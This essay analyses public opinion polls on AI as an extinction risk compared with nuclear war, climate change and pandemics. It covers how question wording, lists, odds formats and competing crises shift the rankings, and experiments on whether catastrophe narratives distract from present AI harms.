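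People who expected AI to do more harm than good were much more likely to worry about it. This expectation predicted worry better than a belief in extinction did, so the worry was not mainly about extinction. Elsey and Moss suggested that job losses and similar harms are easier to picture than the end of humanity.

### Since 2023

The poll is more than three years old, and opinion has changed on some of its questions. In 2023, 48% expected AI to do more good than harm and 31% expected more harm than good. In Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, 34% expected more good and 53% expected more harm.

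But we don't know how much of that reversal comes from differences in wording. Monmouth University asked a similar question in January 2023, three months before Rethink Priorities, and found that only 9% expected AI to do more good than harm, while 41% expected more harm than good. Monmouth had described AI as computers that can think for themselves, which may have made people imagine something hostile. Quinnipiac is a better guide because it asked the same question in 2025 and 2026, and it found a substantial rise in pessimism.

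Support for a pause has hardly changed by comparison, at 51% in Rethink Priorities' 2023 poll and 48% in Public First's later one. Opposition was 25% in the first poll and 31% in the second. The questions were again worded differently. Rethink Priorities asked about a pause that some technology leaders had called for, while Public First asked people to weigh lower risks against the benefits of more advanced AI.

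The closest recent equivalent to the 2023 comparison is The Argument's poll of registered voters, conducted from 29 May to 3 June 2026. But it compared AI with other political issues rather than other causes of extinction, so it doesn't show whether voters still think nuclear war is the greater danger.

The single-issue polls support the conclusion that most Americans do not dismiss the danger from AI as science fiction. Only a quarter told Quinnipiac that they were not so concerned or not concerned at all, and no more than a third of people in any of the six countries Public First polled saw a very low risk or none. Majorities appear under different wordings and among both Trump and Harris voters, so they are unlikely to result from one badly written question.

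None of this shows that AI ranks first. In YouGov's April 2023 list, the 46% concerned about AI can be compared with the 66% concerned about nuclear weapons, but Quinnipiac's 73% has no comparable figure for another threat. AI would have ranked second if 85% of the same respondents had been concerned about nuclear war when asked the same question, and first if 60% had been.

Asking about a second AI issue can change how important the first one looks. In an Associated Press-NORC poll reported in Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, about eight in ten US adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Human control would look like a leading priority if the pollsters had asked nothing else, but people were about as likely to want the government to protect workers. One respondent, Minnesota truck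 driver Ron Theusch, mentioned the film in which robots come back and kill everybody and said he did not know where AI would end up, but his main worry was losing his job to a self-driving truck.

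## Why does the form of the question change the ranking?

Pollsters can get different rankings from the same people even if nobody's opinion changes. Suppose, for example, that 100 people score four threats from 0 (no worry) to 10 (extreme worry). They fall into four groups, and everyone within a group gives the same scores.

| People in the group | Nuclear war | Climate change | Pandemic | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
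| 40 | 9 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| 35 | 7 | 9 | 5 | 6 |
| 10 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| 15 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 4 |

The pollster can summarise these scores in several ways, and AI's place ranges from joint first to last.

| What the pollster reports | Nuclear war | Climate change | Pandemic | AI | AI's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share who score the threat 6 or more | 85% | 50% | 55% | 85% | Joint first |
| Share who score it 7 or more | 75% | 35% | 55% | 10% | Last |
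| Share who call it the single worst | 40% | 35% | 15% | 10% | Last |
| Share who put it in their top two | 85% | 50% | 55% | 10% | Last |
| Share who put it in their top three | 100% | 50% | 65% | 85% | Second |
| Average score | 7.40 | 6.45 | 6.25 | 6.00 | Last |

Three-quarters of these people give AI a 6. If the pollster counts a 6 as "concerned", AI ranks above climate change, 85% to 50%. If the pollster asks for the single worst threat, climate change ranks above AI, 35% to 10%, because most people who worry about AI worry about something else more. The number of threats people can pick matters just as much. If they pick two, 10% include AI and 50% include climate change. If they pick three, AI rises to 85% and climate change stays at 50%.

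In a direct comparison, AI and climate change would tie, because 50 people score AI higher and 50 score climate change higher. Climate change has the higher average only because the people who score it above AI do so by wider margins.

The questions measure different things, so none of these results is the true ranking. The share who score AI 6 or more shows how many people take it seriously, while the share who call it the worst shows how many put it first. Rethink Priorities' April 2023 poll found the same pattern among real Americans, in that far more of them thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction than chose it as the most likely cause.

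Unlike the fictional people, real people often don't have fixed opinions. The sociologist Howard Schuman warned in 2008, in a passage quoted by the political science site Good Authority, that people who take poll percentages too literally forget that the questions shape the answers too. A question can affect which threats people think of, how they judge them and what numbers they give. Researchers have studied some of these effects in surveys about AI, but the best evidence for others comes from experiments on unrelated subjects, such as second-hand dictionaries.

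### Naming a threat and recognising it

People may not think of AI until somebody mentions it. Elsey and Moss (2024), in *British public perception of existential risks*, asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. They recruited people through Prolific and weighted the answers to match the adult population. A language model sorted the answers into categories, and a person checked its work.

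YouGov had asked a similar question in 2023, but had shown people a list and let them select up to three causes.

| Cause of extinction | Free recall, 2024 | YouGov's list, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | 38% |
| Nuclear war or weapons of mass destruction | 42% | 55% |
| Pandemic | 37% | 29% |
| Asteroid or other cosmic event | 25% | 20% |
| AI | 9% | 17% |

The share of people who named AI was about half as large without a list, while the share who named climate change was 20 points higher. Fewer people also seem to have named nuclear war without a list, but that is partly because many just wrote "war", which Elsey and Moss counted separately.

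Both columns show British opinion, because Elsey and Moss describe YouGov's 2023 poll as a survey of the British public. We therefore can't use the 17% to judge whether Americans' views on AI have changed since 2023.

About 90% of the people in the free-recall survey named exactly three causes, while YouGov's respondents seem to have selected about two each. The extra answers in the free-recall survey should have raised the share of people naming each cause, so AI's drop from YouGov's list is larger than it looks. AI made up roughly one in 12 of the selections from YouGov's list, but only about one in 30 of the answers people wrote themselves.

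Elsey and Moss offer two tentative explanations. Without prompting, people may not think of AI as a cause of extinction, but they may find the idea plausible when they see it listed. Or they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly, and seeing it listed reassures them that it is an acceptable answer.

Fear of looking silly is probably the weaker explanation. People typed their answers into an online form, with no interviewer, and some of them named God or aliens. When Rethink Priorities tested for embarrassment among Americans in 2023, it found at most a modest amount. The year between the two British surveys is also unlikely to explain the gap. If anything, more people were naming AI unprompted over that period, at least in the Existential Risk Observatory's American samples.

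Giving people a list doesn't always lead more of them to choose AI. More people named it unprompted in the Observatory's latest round than selected it from YouGov's American lists. But the Observatory's sample was much smaller than Elsey and Moss's, so the British comparison is more reliable.

Offering a list of answers can greatly increase how often people choose problems they seldom raise themselves. In a 1987 experiment, Schuman and Jacqueline Scott asked some Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. They offered others a list of four rarely mentioned problems (the energy shortage, the quality of public schools, legalised abortion and pollution) but let them name a different one instead. About 2% of people without the list named one of the four, compared with 60% of those with it.

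The effect also appears in questions that aren't about public problems. *other problems with polls*, a page from an online psychology textbook, cites an experiment by Schuman and Stanley Presser that asked what is most important for children to learn to prepare them for life. When "to think for themselves" was on a list of answers, 61.5% chose it, but when people answered in their own words, only 4.6% gave that answer.

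Schuman and Scott's list contained only rare answers, so their experiment probably exaggerates the effect of adding AI to a list of obvious threats. In YouGov's poll, people could still choose nuclear war, and most did. Schuman and Scott's experiment still shows that people tend to choose from the listed options, even when they are free to give a different answer.

*Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?*, an experimental study of American public opinion, found that answers to open questions reflect people's important concerns, not only what they happen to remember. So the 9% for AI in Britain is probably a fair estimate of how many people already regarded it as a leading threat, while the 17% also includes people who needed a reminder.

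Despite the gap, AI's rank barely changed. It came below nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and cosmic events in both British surveys. The method had more effect on the order of the top two, with climate change first when respondents named risks unprompted and nuclear war first when they were given a list.

### What is on the list, and how the pollster divides it

A threat can't rank if pollsters leave it out. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ views of global threats differ by party, age* (2025) reports a March 2025 survey that asked 3,605 US adults about five possible threats to the country, none of which was AI. Of those surveyed, 70% saw the spread of false information online as a major threat, 61% saw terrorism as one and 51% climate change. The other two threats were the global economy and infectious diseases. Some people may have had AI in mind when they answered about false information,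 but nobody can tell how many.

Adding AI to that survey would probably have barely changed the other results, because people rated each threat separately. Majorities of Democrats rated each of the five as a major threat, and could have done the same for a sixth.

When people can choose only a few threats, adding one to the list can take choices away from the others. In the fictional survey, 10% of people put AI in their top two. If the pollster dropped the pandemic from the list, the 40 people who had it second would choose AI instead. AI's share would rise to 50%, level with climate change, even though nobody had become more worried about AI.

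This kind of competition may explain an odd result in the British survey. People who voted for Reform UK, a right-wing party, tended to be the most likely to name AI. Elsey and Moss had no ready explanation, since Reform's manifesto did not raise concerns about AI. But they noted that Reform voters were much less likely to name climate change, which may have left them room to name a less obvious threat. The same thing probably happened among Republicans in the Chicago Council's poll. Elsey and Moss suggest having people rate each threat instead, which would show whether Reform voters are really more worried about AI.

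Even in free recall, the ranking depends on how researchers group the answers. Climate change was the top single category in the British survey, with 58%. But if researchers combine weapons of mass destruction with war in general, war leads with 75%, and climate change combined with pollution and other environmental problems comes second with 65%.

The combined categories are probably fairer. Elsey and Moss found that people who named nuclear weapons were unlikely to name war as well, and people who named climate change were unlikely to name the environment. Many respondents seem to have had one fear and described it in either general or specific terms. The choice of categories also affects AI. Elsey and Moss and the Existential Risk Observatory put "technology" in a different category, so neither counted people who wrote "technology" with AI in mind under AI.

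Dividing a threat into parts can also make people think it more likely, an effect psychologists call unpacking. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained it in 1994 with support theory, which holds that people judge the probability of a description of an event, not of the event itself, and that a more detailed description brings more evidence to mind. In one of their experiments, people put the chance that an American's death would be due to natural causes at 58% on average. When others judged heart disease, cancer and "other natural causes" separately, their answers added up to 73%.

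Unpacking a threat into several items may raise or lower AI's ranking, depending on which threat the pollster divides. A list with one item for AI and several for war would remind people of many ways a war could start but leave them to imagine how AI could cause a disaster. A list with one item for war and separate items for AI-designed pathogens, AI-run cyberattacks and loss of control would do the reverse.

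The closest evidence on extinction comes from YouGov's April 2023 poll on nine threats. Before mentioning any cause, YouGov asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. Later in the poll, 66% were at least somewhat concerned that nuclear weapons would end it. So at least 23% of respondents were concerned about nuclear weapons ending the human race but had not reported concern about its end when asked earlier.

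YouGov called this an example of the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a specific event more probable than a general one that includes it. The label doesn't quite fit, because the poll measured concern rather than probability. People who had not thought about extinction for years might also have become more concerned as the poll went on. For AI, the gap was only three points (46% against 43%), too small to support a firm conclusion.

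Unpacking may also partly explain why people in Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey thought specific AI problems more likely than harm from AI in general, although the questions set different thresholds for harm. A better test would ask a random half of respondents about AI as a whole and the other half about its separate dangers, using the same definition of harm for both.

A related effect, partition dependence, occurs when people divide a total among several possibilities. The decision researchers Craig Fox and Robert Clemen found that people lean towards giving each listed possibility an equal share and adjust too little for what they know. Suppose people divide 100% among war, climate change, a pandemic and AI as the cause of the next global catastrophe. An equal division gives AI 25%. If the list splits war into nuclear, biological and conventional war, it has six possibilities, and an equal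 share for AI is only about 17%.

Fox and Clemen did not study AI. Their finding applies only loosely to most polls on threats, in which people select or rate items rather than divide a total. It matters more for forecasts that split an overall risk of catastrophe among its causes.

### Judging AI alone or beside other threats

Some qualities are hard to judge without a comparison. Christopher Hsee, a behavioural scientist at the University of Chicago, called this evaluability and demonstrated it in 1996 with two second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered an average of $24 for the intact one and $20 for the torn one, but people who saw both offered $19 and $27.

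Hsee argues that few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone knows that a torn cover is bad. The cover therefore matters most when people see one dictionary, and the number of entries starts to matter when they can compare.

A similar reversal can occur with public problems. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman described people deciding how much to give to protect dolphins from pollution and to help farm workers who get skin cancer from long hours in the sun. People gave more to the dolphins when they considered one cause at a time, but more to the farm workers when they considered both, because the comparison made it obvious that only one cause was about human beings.

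Someone asked about AI alone has no obvious standard for a "moderate" risk and may answer according to how uneasy the subject makes them. If the same page also asks about nuclear war, they might compare weapons that already exist with a system that nobody has built, and rate AI lower. But the comparison could also raise AI's rating, for instance if it led people to think about whether anyone would survive.

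The limited evidence suggests that listing other threats alongside AI has little effect on how people rate AI. In April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 adults about AI without mentioning other threats, and 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned that it would end the human race. A few days later it asked 1,000 adult citizens about AI alongside eight other possible causes, and 18% were very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned, for the same total of 46%.

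These two polls were not a controlled experiment, because YouGov also changed the earlier questions and did not ask people who thought extinction by AI impossible how concerned they were. Two effects could therefore have cancelled out. Still, if thinking about AI next to nuclear weapons made people much less concerned, the difference should have been visible.

The gap between single-issue polls and lists can appear without evaluability, since the fictional survey produces the same gap with people whose opinions never change. To test whether evaluability also contributes, a pollster would have to randomly assign people to rate AI either alone or beside other threats, using the same scale.

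### Worry and likelihood

Among the nine threats in YouGov's poll, AI ranked fifth for concern, just below a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%), but seventh for likelihood, ahead of only a global inability to have children and an alien invasion. Answers about an act of God also differed, with far more people thinking one likely than being concerned about one. The table gives the six threats for which YouGov reported both figures.

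| Possible cause of extinction | At least somewhat concerned | At least somewhat likely |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 66% | 70% |
| World war | 66% | 67% |
| AI | 46% | 44% |
| Act of God | 42% | 62% |
| Global inability to have children | 31% | 36% |
| Alien invasion | 25% | 25% |

AI is the only one of the six that more people were concerned about than thought likely. The two-point difference could be chance, but AI would rank lower for likelihood than for concern even without it. An asteroid impact, which concerned only 37% of people, and an act of God both ranked below AI for concern but above it for likelihood.

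The asteroid's rise may be reasonable. An impact large enough to end humanity is very unlikely in anyone's lifetime, but the chance is much higher over millions of years, so a person can think one is likely eventually and still not worry about it. AI would be a more immediate danger. If people were thinking this way, the time horizon explains some of the difference between the two rankings, and asking about the next 50 years might bring them closer.

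AI's place in the ranking also depends on who is answering, more than that of nuclear weapons does. Among people who used AI tools at least somewhat often, 63% were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. For nuclear weapons, the figures were 70% and 69%. Concern about AI was also higher among under-30s (60%) than among people aged 65 and over (30%), but YouGov found no age difference for nuclear weapons or world war. Young people probably use AI tools more, so use alone may not explain the first gap. A sample with too many young people or frequent AI users would rank AI higher for concern.

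### Percentages and odds

Estimates of very small probabilities can change enormously with how people express them. The Forecasting Research Institute found this when it surveyed members of the public as a comparison group for a forecasting tournament in 2022.

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the experiment in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). People recruited through Prolific first estimated the chance of several disasters by 2100. Their median estimate was 5% for human extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

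The researchers then asked the same people again, after giving them examples of events with known probabilities, such as a coin landing on tails (1 in 2) and death by lightning (1 in 300,000). This time they asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The median estimate of the chance of extinction fell to 1 in 15 million, and the median estimate for extinction by AI fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower than 2%.

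An earlier Rethink Priorities survey of Americans produced a much higher estimate. According to Elsey and Moss, its median was about a 15% chance of extinction by AI before 2100, although the most common answer was about 1%. Three surveys of the public have put the chance at 15%, 2% and 1 in 30 million. The last two figures came from the same people, and the 15% came from a different sample.

Karger thinks this happens because people often don't know the difference between small probabilities, such as 2% and 1 in 300,000. He gave the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who told a podcast that she was an optimist about AI and then put the chance of extinction at around 15%, which she apparently considered low.

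The lower figures aren't necessarily more accurate. When the researchers removed the smallest probabilities from the examples, several people chose the lowest one that remained. Karger said this may mean people are poor at judging small probabilities, or that they just wanted to convey that the risk was very low. In that case, the number depends more on the examples than on any belief about AI.

The experiment also changed both the examples and the form of the answer at once. In the comments on Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one reader attributed the effect mainly to the form, because people usually see odds for rare events such as lottery wins and percentages for ordinary ones such as elections. Another suspected the examples and proposed repeating the test with the same rare events given as percentages and more common events, such as a die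 landing on five, given as odds, which would separate the two explanations.

The institute also did not run the test on experts or on superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. One of its employees expected a smaller effect for both groups, since superforecasters are used to probabilities and experts have usually thought about the subject before. The first reader accepted this but said the effect could be a thousand times smaller and still matter a great deal. I find that objection hard to dismiss, because an expert's 3% would mean something very different if the same expert wrote "1 in 5,000" on another form.

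The change had much less effect on AI's share of the total risk. AI's median was 40% of the median for extinction from any cause when people used percentages and 50% when they used odds. The result is strong evidence against taking the size of public estimates literally, but it is not evidence that the scale changes AI's rank. The rank is more likely to be wrong when an analyst compares estimates from different methods, such as a percentage from a survey about AI and a figure for asteroids that astronomers calculated from past impacts.

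Offering a set of ranges may also affect the answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard University event, using a question adapted from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The researchers had written in their own numbers, and their median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment was 5%. The audience chose from ranges, and the median answer before the event began was between 40% and 60%. The paper lists the ranges as one possible reason for the difference, along with a change in the wording and the two years between the surveys. The most obvious reason is that people who attend an event about extinction by AI are likely to be worried about it already.

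Figures in the news could have a similar effect to the examples in Karger's survey. In September 2026, after the Anthropic researcher's resignation post drew more than 110 million views, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that millions of people had discovered AI researchers' estimates of 10%, 20% or more. Someone who has just read those numbers may regard 5% as a cautious answer. Few people have heard a comparable figure for a pandemic or a nuclear war, so the publicity could raise estimates for AI but not for other threats.

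### Agreement, missing opinions and question order

People tend to agree with statements that pollsters put to them, whatever the statements say. Survey researchers call this acquiescence. *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) covers it in a review of how wording, form and order affect answers.

Researchers measure the effect of a question's form by giving random halves of a sample different versions of the question. *Replication of Two GSS Question Form Effect Experiments* (Schuman and Scott, 1988) describes such a test in the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans. Half the sample was asked to agree or disagree with a statement about women in politics, and the other half got a different form of the question. The form affected the answers in 1974 and generally did so again in 1982.

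This experiment had nothing to do with AI, but the same habit could inflate the share who agree that AI threatens humanity. If a pollster uses the same agree-or-disagree form for every threat, all the shares may rise and the order may stay the same. The ranking becomes unreliable when one threat's share comes from an agree-or-disagree question and another's from a choice between two opposing views. People without a firm opinion are probably the most likely to go along with a statement, which would raise AI's share more than nuclear war's.

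In the same General Social Survey experiments, offering a "don't know" option in a question about the courts also changed the answers. Effortmark's *Book review* (2011) of Schuman and Presser's book on survey experiments recommends including that option when a pollster wants informed opinion. This could matter for AI, since 15% of Zhang and Dafoe's respondents said they did not know how large its impact would be. Without the option, some of them might have chosen a middling answer, which many polls would have counted as concern.

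Earlier questions can influence the answers to later ones. American survey researchers found that people reported more general happiness if they had just answered a question about their marriage. The increase came mostly from people with very happy marriages, presumably because the question had reminded them of something good. By the same reasoning, people could report more worry about extinction if the pollster had just asked them about AI escaping human control.

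YouGov revised its questions in April 2023 with this problem in mind. In its earlier, larger poll, people answered a question about AI surpassing human intelligence and another that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity" before the questions about extinction. In the later poll, YouGov dropped the first question and moved the second after the extinction questions, and concern about AI stayed at 46%. Other changes could have hidden an effect, but the result gives no sign that the alarming questions had inflated the original figure.

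YouGov also tested the wording of its question about a pause in AI development, this time by randomly assigning people to one of three versions. A third got a plain question, a third got the original version with the technology leaders' warning, and a third got a version that added the critics' case for the benefits of AI.

| Version of the question | Support a pause | Oppose a pause |
|---|---|---|
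| No arguments | 57% | 22% |
| Warning only | 61% | 19% |
| Warning and the critics' reply | 60% | 20% |

YouGov concluded that the wording had little effect. But each group had only about 330 people, which gives each figure a margin of error of more than five points, so the test could easily have missed a small effect. The test also measured support for a pause, which people can favor wherever they rank AI among other threats.

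The original wording drew 69% support in the first, larger poll and 61% in the second. That eight-point gap is twice as large as any difference between the three versions. Perhaps the open letter calling for a pause was fresher in people's minds during the first poll, or perhaps the second poll's questions about nuclear weapons, pandemics and asteroids made a pause on AI seem less urgent.

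## Does raising alarm about one threat change concern about the others?

If a few questions about nuclear weapons can make AI seem less urgent, a real nuclear crisis might do the same on a larger scale. Some psychologists think that people have a limited capacity for concern, which they call the finite pool of worry, so a new threat reduces concern about an old one. If they are right, campaigners who raise alarm about AI also lower concern about war, disease or the climate, and concern about AI falls whenever a war or a pandemic fills the news.

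Rankings alone can't show whether alarm about one threat changes concern about the others. When one threat overtakes another, people may be worrying less about the threat that fell, or they may only be worrying more about the one that rose. To tell which, researchers have to measure concern about each threat separately, before and after something alarming happens.

### A limited budget of worry

Elke Weber, a psychologist who studies decisions about risk, proposed the idea in 1997 to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls. In *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006), she argued that people take precautions when they feel worried, and that recent personal experience strongly affects how they judge a risk. She also called for care in raising concern about global warming, because doing so could reduce concern about other relevant risks.

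Early studies seemed to support her. Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025), in *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, describe British and American research in which concern about climate change fell after the 2008 recession. They also cite a study of Argentine farmers in which more concern about the climate went with less concern about politics. But a recession changes many things at once, including what politicians and newspapers talk about, so it is hard to be sure that money worries displaced concern about the climate.

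The Covid-19 pandemic provided a sharper test, because it was sudden and affected almost everyone. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, three months into the country's restrictions, for *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (2021). Answers to three of the four questions about how serious climate change was hardly changed. On the fourth, about its seriousness for "you and your family", the average fell by a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. People became very slightly more convinced that climate change was real and caused by humans.

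One of the researchers, Lorraine Whitmarsh, had found signs of displacement after the 2008 recession. She and her colleagues suggest that climate change may since have become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry, because opinions tend to settle as a subject becomes familiar. If so, worry about AI may be easier to displace than worry about climate change, since many people only recently started to think of AI as a danger.

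In the same survey, the ranking also changed with the place the question asked about. The same people answered all three versions on the same day. Asked which was the bigger threat to the future of the UK, 43% chose Covid-19 and 42% climate change. For Europe, climate change led by 45% to 40%, and for the world by 55% to 33%.

What people talked about changed much more than what they believed. Evensen and colleagues also analysed nearly 124 million tweets from the UK and found that the share containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% in the months after it began. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, found the same contrast in the United States, Italy and China. As attention to Covid-19 rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. The researchers, who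 include Weber herself, found limited support for the original hypothesis and propose a finite pool of attention instead.

Attention to a threat can recover after it falls. *Competing for a Finite Pool of Attention in Social Media* (2026) cites research in which attention to the climate dropped steeply when the pandemic began, then rose back towards its earlier level.

The Existential Risk Observatory's surveys ask people to name three threats without giving them a list, which measures something close to attention rather than worry. A new war could therefore push AI out of people's answers even if they feared AI as much as before. Answers to questions that ask people to rate each threat separately should change less.

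The evidence on support for policies fits Weber's original idea better. In April 2020, Bostrom, Böhm and colleagues (2020), in *Credible Threat*, randomly assigned 3,203 US adults to answer questions about either the coronavirus or climate change. At the end, 800 of them could tick any of six kinds of research for the government to fund, three for each threat. Those asked about climate change chose an average of 1.00 kinds of climate research, compared with 0.61 among those asked about the coronavirus. The difference was smaller for pandemic research, with an average of 1.72 among those asked about the coronavirus and 1.45 among those asked about climate change.

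But there was no third group that answered questions about neither threat, so we can't tell whether thinking about the coronavirus lowered support for climate research or thinking about the climate raised it. Bostrom and colleagues also found that people who supported more policies against one threat tended to support more against the other (a correlation of 0.41). They call this crowding in, meaning that someone who comes to see one global danger as a job for governments may take the same view of the next. Crowding in and a limited capacity for concern could both affect the answers, since a person can favour action on every threat and still select fewer survey options for the one they aren't thinking about.

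Results from other countries are just as mixed. During the pandemic, climate concern fell slightly in Norway and rose in several other European countries. Błaszczyk and Dyczek used a telephone survey of 2,014 Ukrainian adults from autumn 2023, in which 52% said the war had changed their lives completely. Yet 49% were rather or very worried about suffering from extreme weather linked to climate change within three years. Without a comparable figure from before the invasion, we can't tell whether that share had fallen, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that people have a small, fixed capacity for worry.

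### Why a war can move a ranking

Russia's invasion of Ukraine also changed opinion in countries that were not fighting. In January 2022, YouGov asked the British public for the most likely causes of human extinction, and 43% chose nuclear war and 42% climate change. After the invasion in February, the share choosing nuclear war rose to 61%, while the shares for climate change (41%) and the other causes hardly changed.

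Respondents could evidently choose more than one cause, since nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic (30%) added up to 115% in January. Many people seem to have added nuclear war to their other choices instead of swapping it for one of them. If YouGov had allowed only one choice, an 18-point rise for nuclear war would have taken 18 points from the other answers, and it would have looked as if the invasion had made people less afraid of climate change. Answers to a single-choice question always come from a finite pool, even if people's concern doesn't.

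The rise seems to have lasted. In YouGov's 2023 British poll, 55% selected nuclear war, 12 points more than before the invasion, although that poll may not have offered exactly the same choices.

One explanation is the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Few Britons had much reason to picture a nuclear attack in January 2022, but by March the news was full of Vladimir Putin's nuclear threats. People may also have been right to change their minds, since a war involving a nuclear power makes a nuclear exchange more likely. But the question was how the human race will end, which may be centuries away. A few weeks of news shouldn't change anyone's answer much, so at least some of the 18 points probably came from how vivid the danger had become.

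The other explanation is dread. Since the 1970s, psychologists have asked people to rate hazards on many qualities, such as how controllable they are and how well science understands them. Two broad qualities have repeatedly stood out: how much dread a hazard inspires and how well people think it is known. In the US survey by Bostrom and colleagues, people who saw a threat as more serious and dreadful supported more research to reduce it, but how well they thought it was understood made no reliable difference.

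Dread probably changes more slowly than availability, because it depends on the kind of harm people imagine. An AI system that escapes human control and threatens everyone has the qualities that tend to inspire dread, but AI has caused no disaster that everyone remembers. If such a disaster happened, AI could rise in the rankings as suddenly as nuclear war did.

Google searches fit this explanation. According to *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when prominent researchers signed a public warning, but remained very low overall. Searches for "AI suicide" rose far higher in August 2025, after news reports about a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot before killing himself. Searches measure attention rather than worry, but they suggest that people pay more attention to one identifiable victim than to a warning about a threat to everyone.

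It is hard to prove from polls taken years apart that concern about one threat displaces concern about others, as a series of American surveys shows. Pew Research Center's *Americans see different global threats facing the country now* (2022) compares the shares who considered each item a major threat to the country in March 2020 and March 2022.

| Major threat to the United States | March 2020 | March 2022 |
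|---|---|---|
| Spread of infectious diseases | 76% | 57% |
| Condition of the global economy | 55% | 63% |
| Russia's power and influence | 58% | 64% |
| Global climate change | 58% | 54% |

Because several threats changed at once, the theory that people have a finite pool of worry could have explained a rise in concern about the climate as easily as the fall. Under that theory, worry about Russia and inflation could have replaced the worry that Covid-19 had released and some of the worry about the climate.

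### Whether stories of AI catastrophe distract from present harms

People who work on AI have been arguing about a version of this problem since the release of ChatGPT. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about AI doomsday while AI was already causing harm. *Big bang, low bar* describes this argument and a similar article in *The Washington Post*. The critics think warnings about extinction draw attention away from biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs, and that this benefits technology companies.

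Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part in more than one. They preregistered the experiments, publishing their hypotheses and plans before collecting data. They ran the first in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans.

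Participants were randomly assigned to four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions, one group about AI as a catastrophic risk, one about its immediate harms and one about its benefits. The fourth group read none. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ between groups only in content.

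For each catastrophic risk, immediate harm and benefit, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing it, how likely it was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be if it happened. Hoes and Gilardi had first asked only about capability, but realised that this question might mix likelihood with impact, so they asked about all three separately in the last experiment.

The catastrophic headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in the first and third experiments. In the first experiment, belief that AI could cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points. It should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from those harms. The rise was smaller in the third experiment and was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing.

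One result suggested distraction. In the second experiment, people who read the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed statistical significance after the same correction. But in the third and largest experiment, the estimate was 0.11 points higher and could easily have been chance. With 69 preregistered hypotheses across the three experiments, a few odd results are expected.

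In every group of the third experiment, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than a catastrophe, and more likely to cause them. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is a little strange because a catastrophe could include human extinction. Perhaps people find it hard to grasp the scale of a catastrophe, or perhaps they gave high ratings to anything that sounded bad.

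These experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people care less about AI's present harms, but weaker evidence about the effect of years of alarming coverage. Participants also rated each danger on its own scale, so they never had to choose between them. If alarm about one danger takes attention away from the others without reducing worry about them, rating scales are unlikely to detect it.

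Hoes and Gilardi also compared two kinds of AI risk with each other, not AI with war or climate change. They did ask how important other societal issues were, but their main published results cover only the ratings of AI. Someone who reads about an AI catastrophe and continues to worry about biased algorithms might still worry less about the climate. The results don't suggest this happens, but they can't rule it out.

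In University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes cautiously concludes that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. Critics can also reply that they were not mainly talking about individual readers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people see AI as human, counts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, regulation and institutional agendas. The research on Covid-19 makes this reply more plausible, because ministers' time and newspapers' front pages are limited, and it was attention that shrank when a new crisis arrived.

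### "Alongside" pandemics and nuclear war

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the warning that caused the peak in searches. In one sentence, it called for the prevention of human extinction by AI to be a global priority "alongside" dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and industry leaders signed the warning, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

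Most polls that use the sentence have found majority support. Rethink Priorities polled 2,407 US adults on it within days of its publication and estimated that 59% of Americans agreed and 26% disagreed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares its results with those of two other polls that used the same wording.

| Who answered | When | Share who agreed |
|---|---|---|
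| 2,407 US adults (Rethink Priorities) | June 2023 | 59% |
| 1,001 US voters (YouGov for the AI Policy Institute) | July 2023 | 70% |
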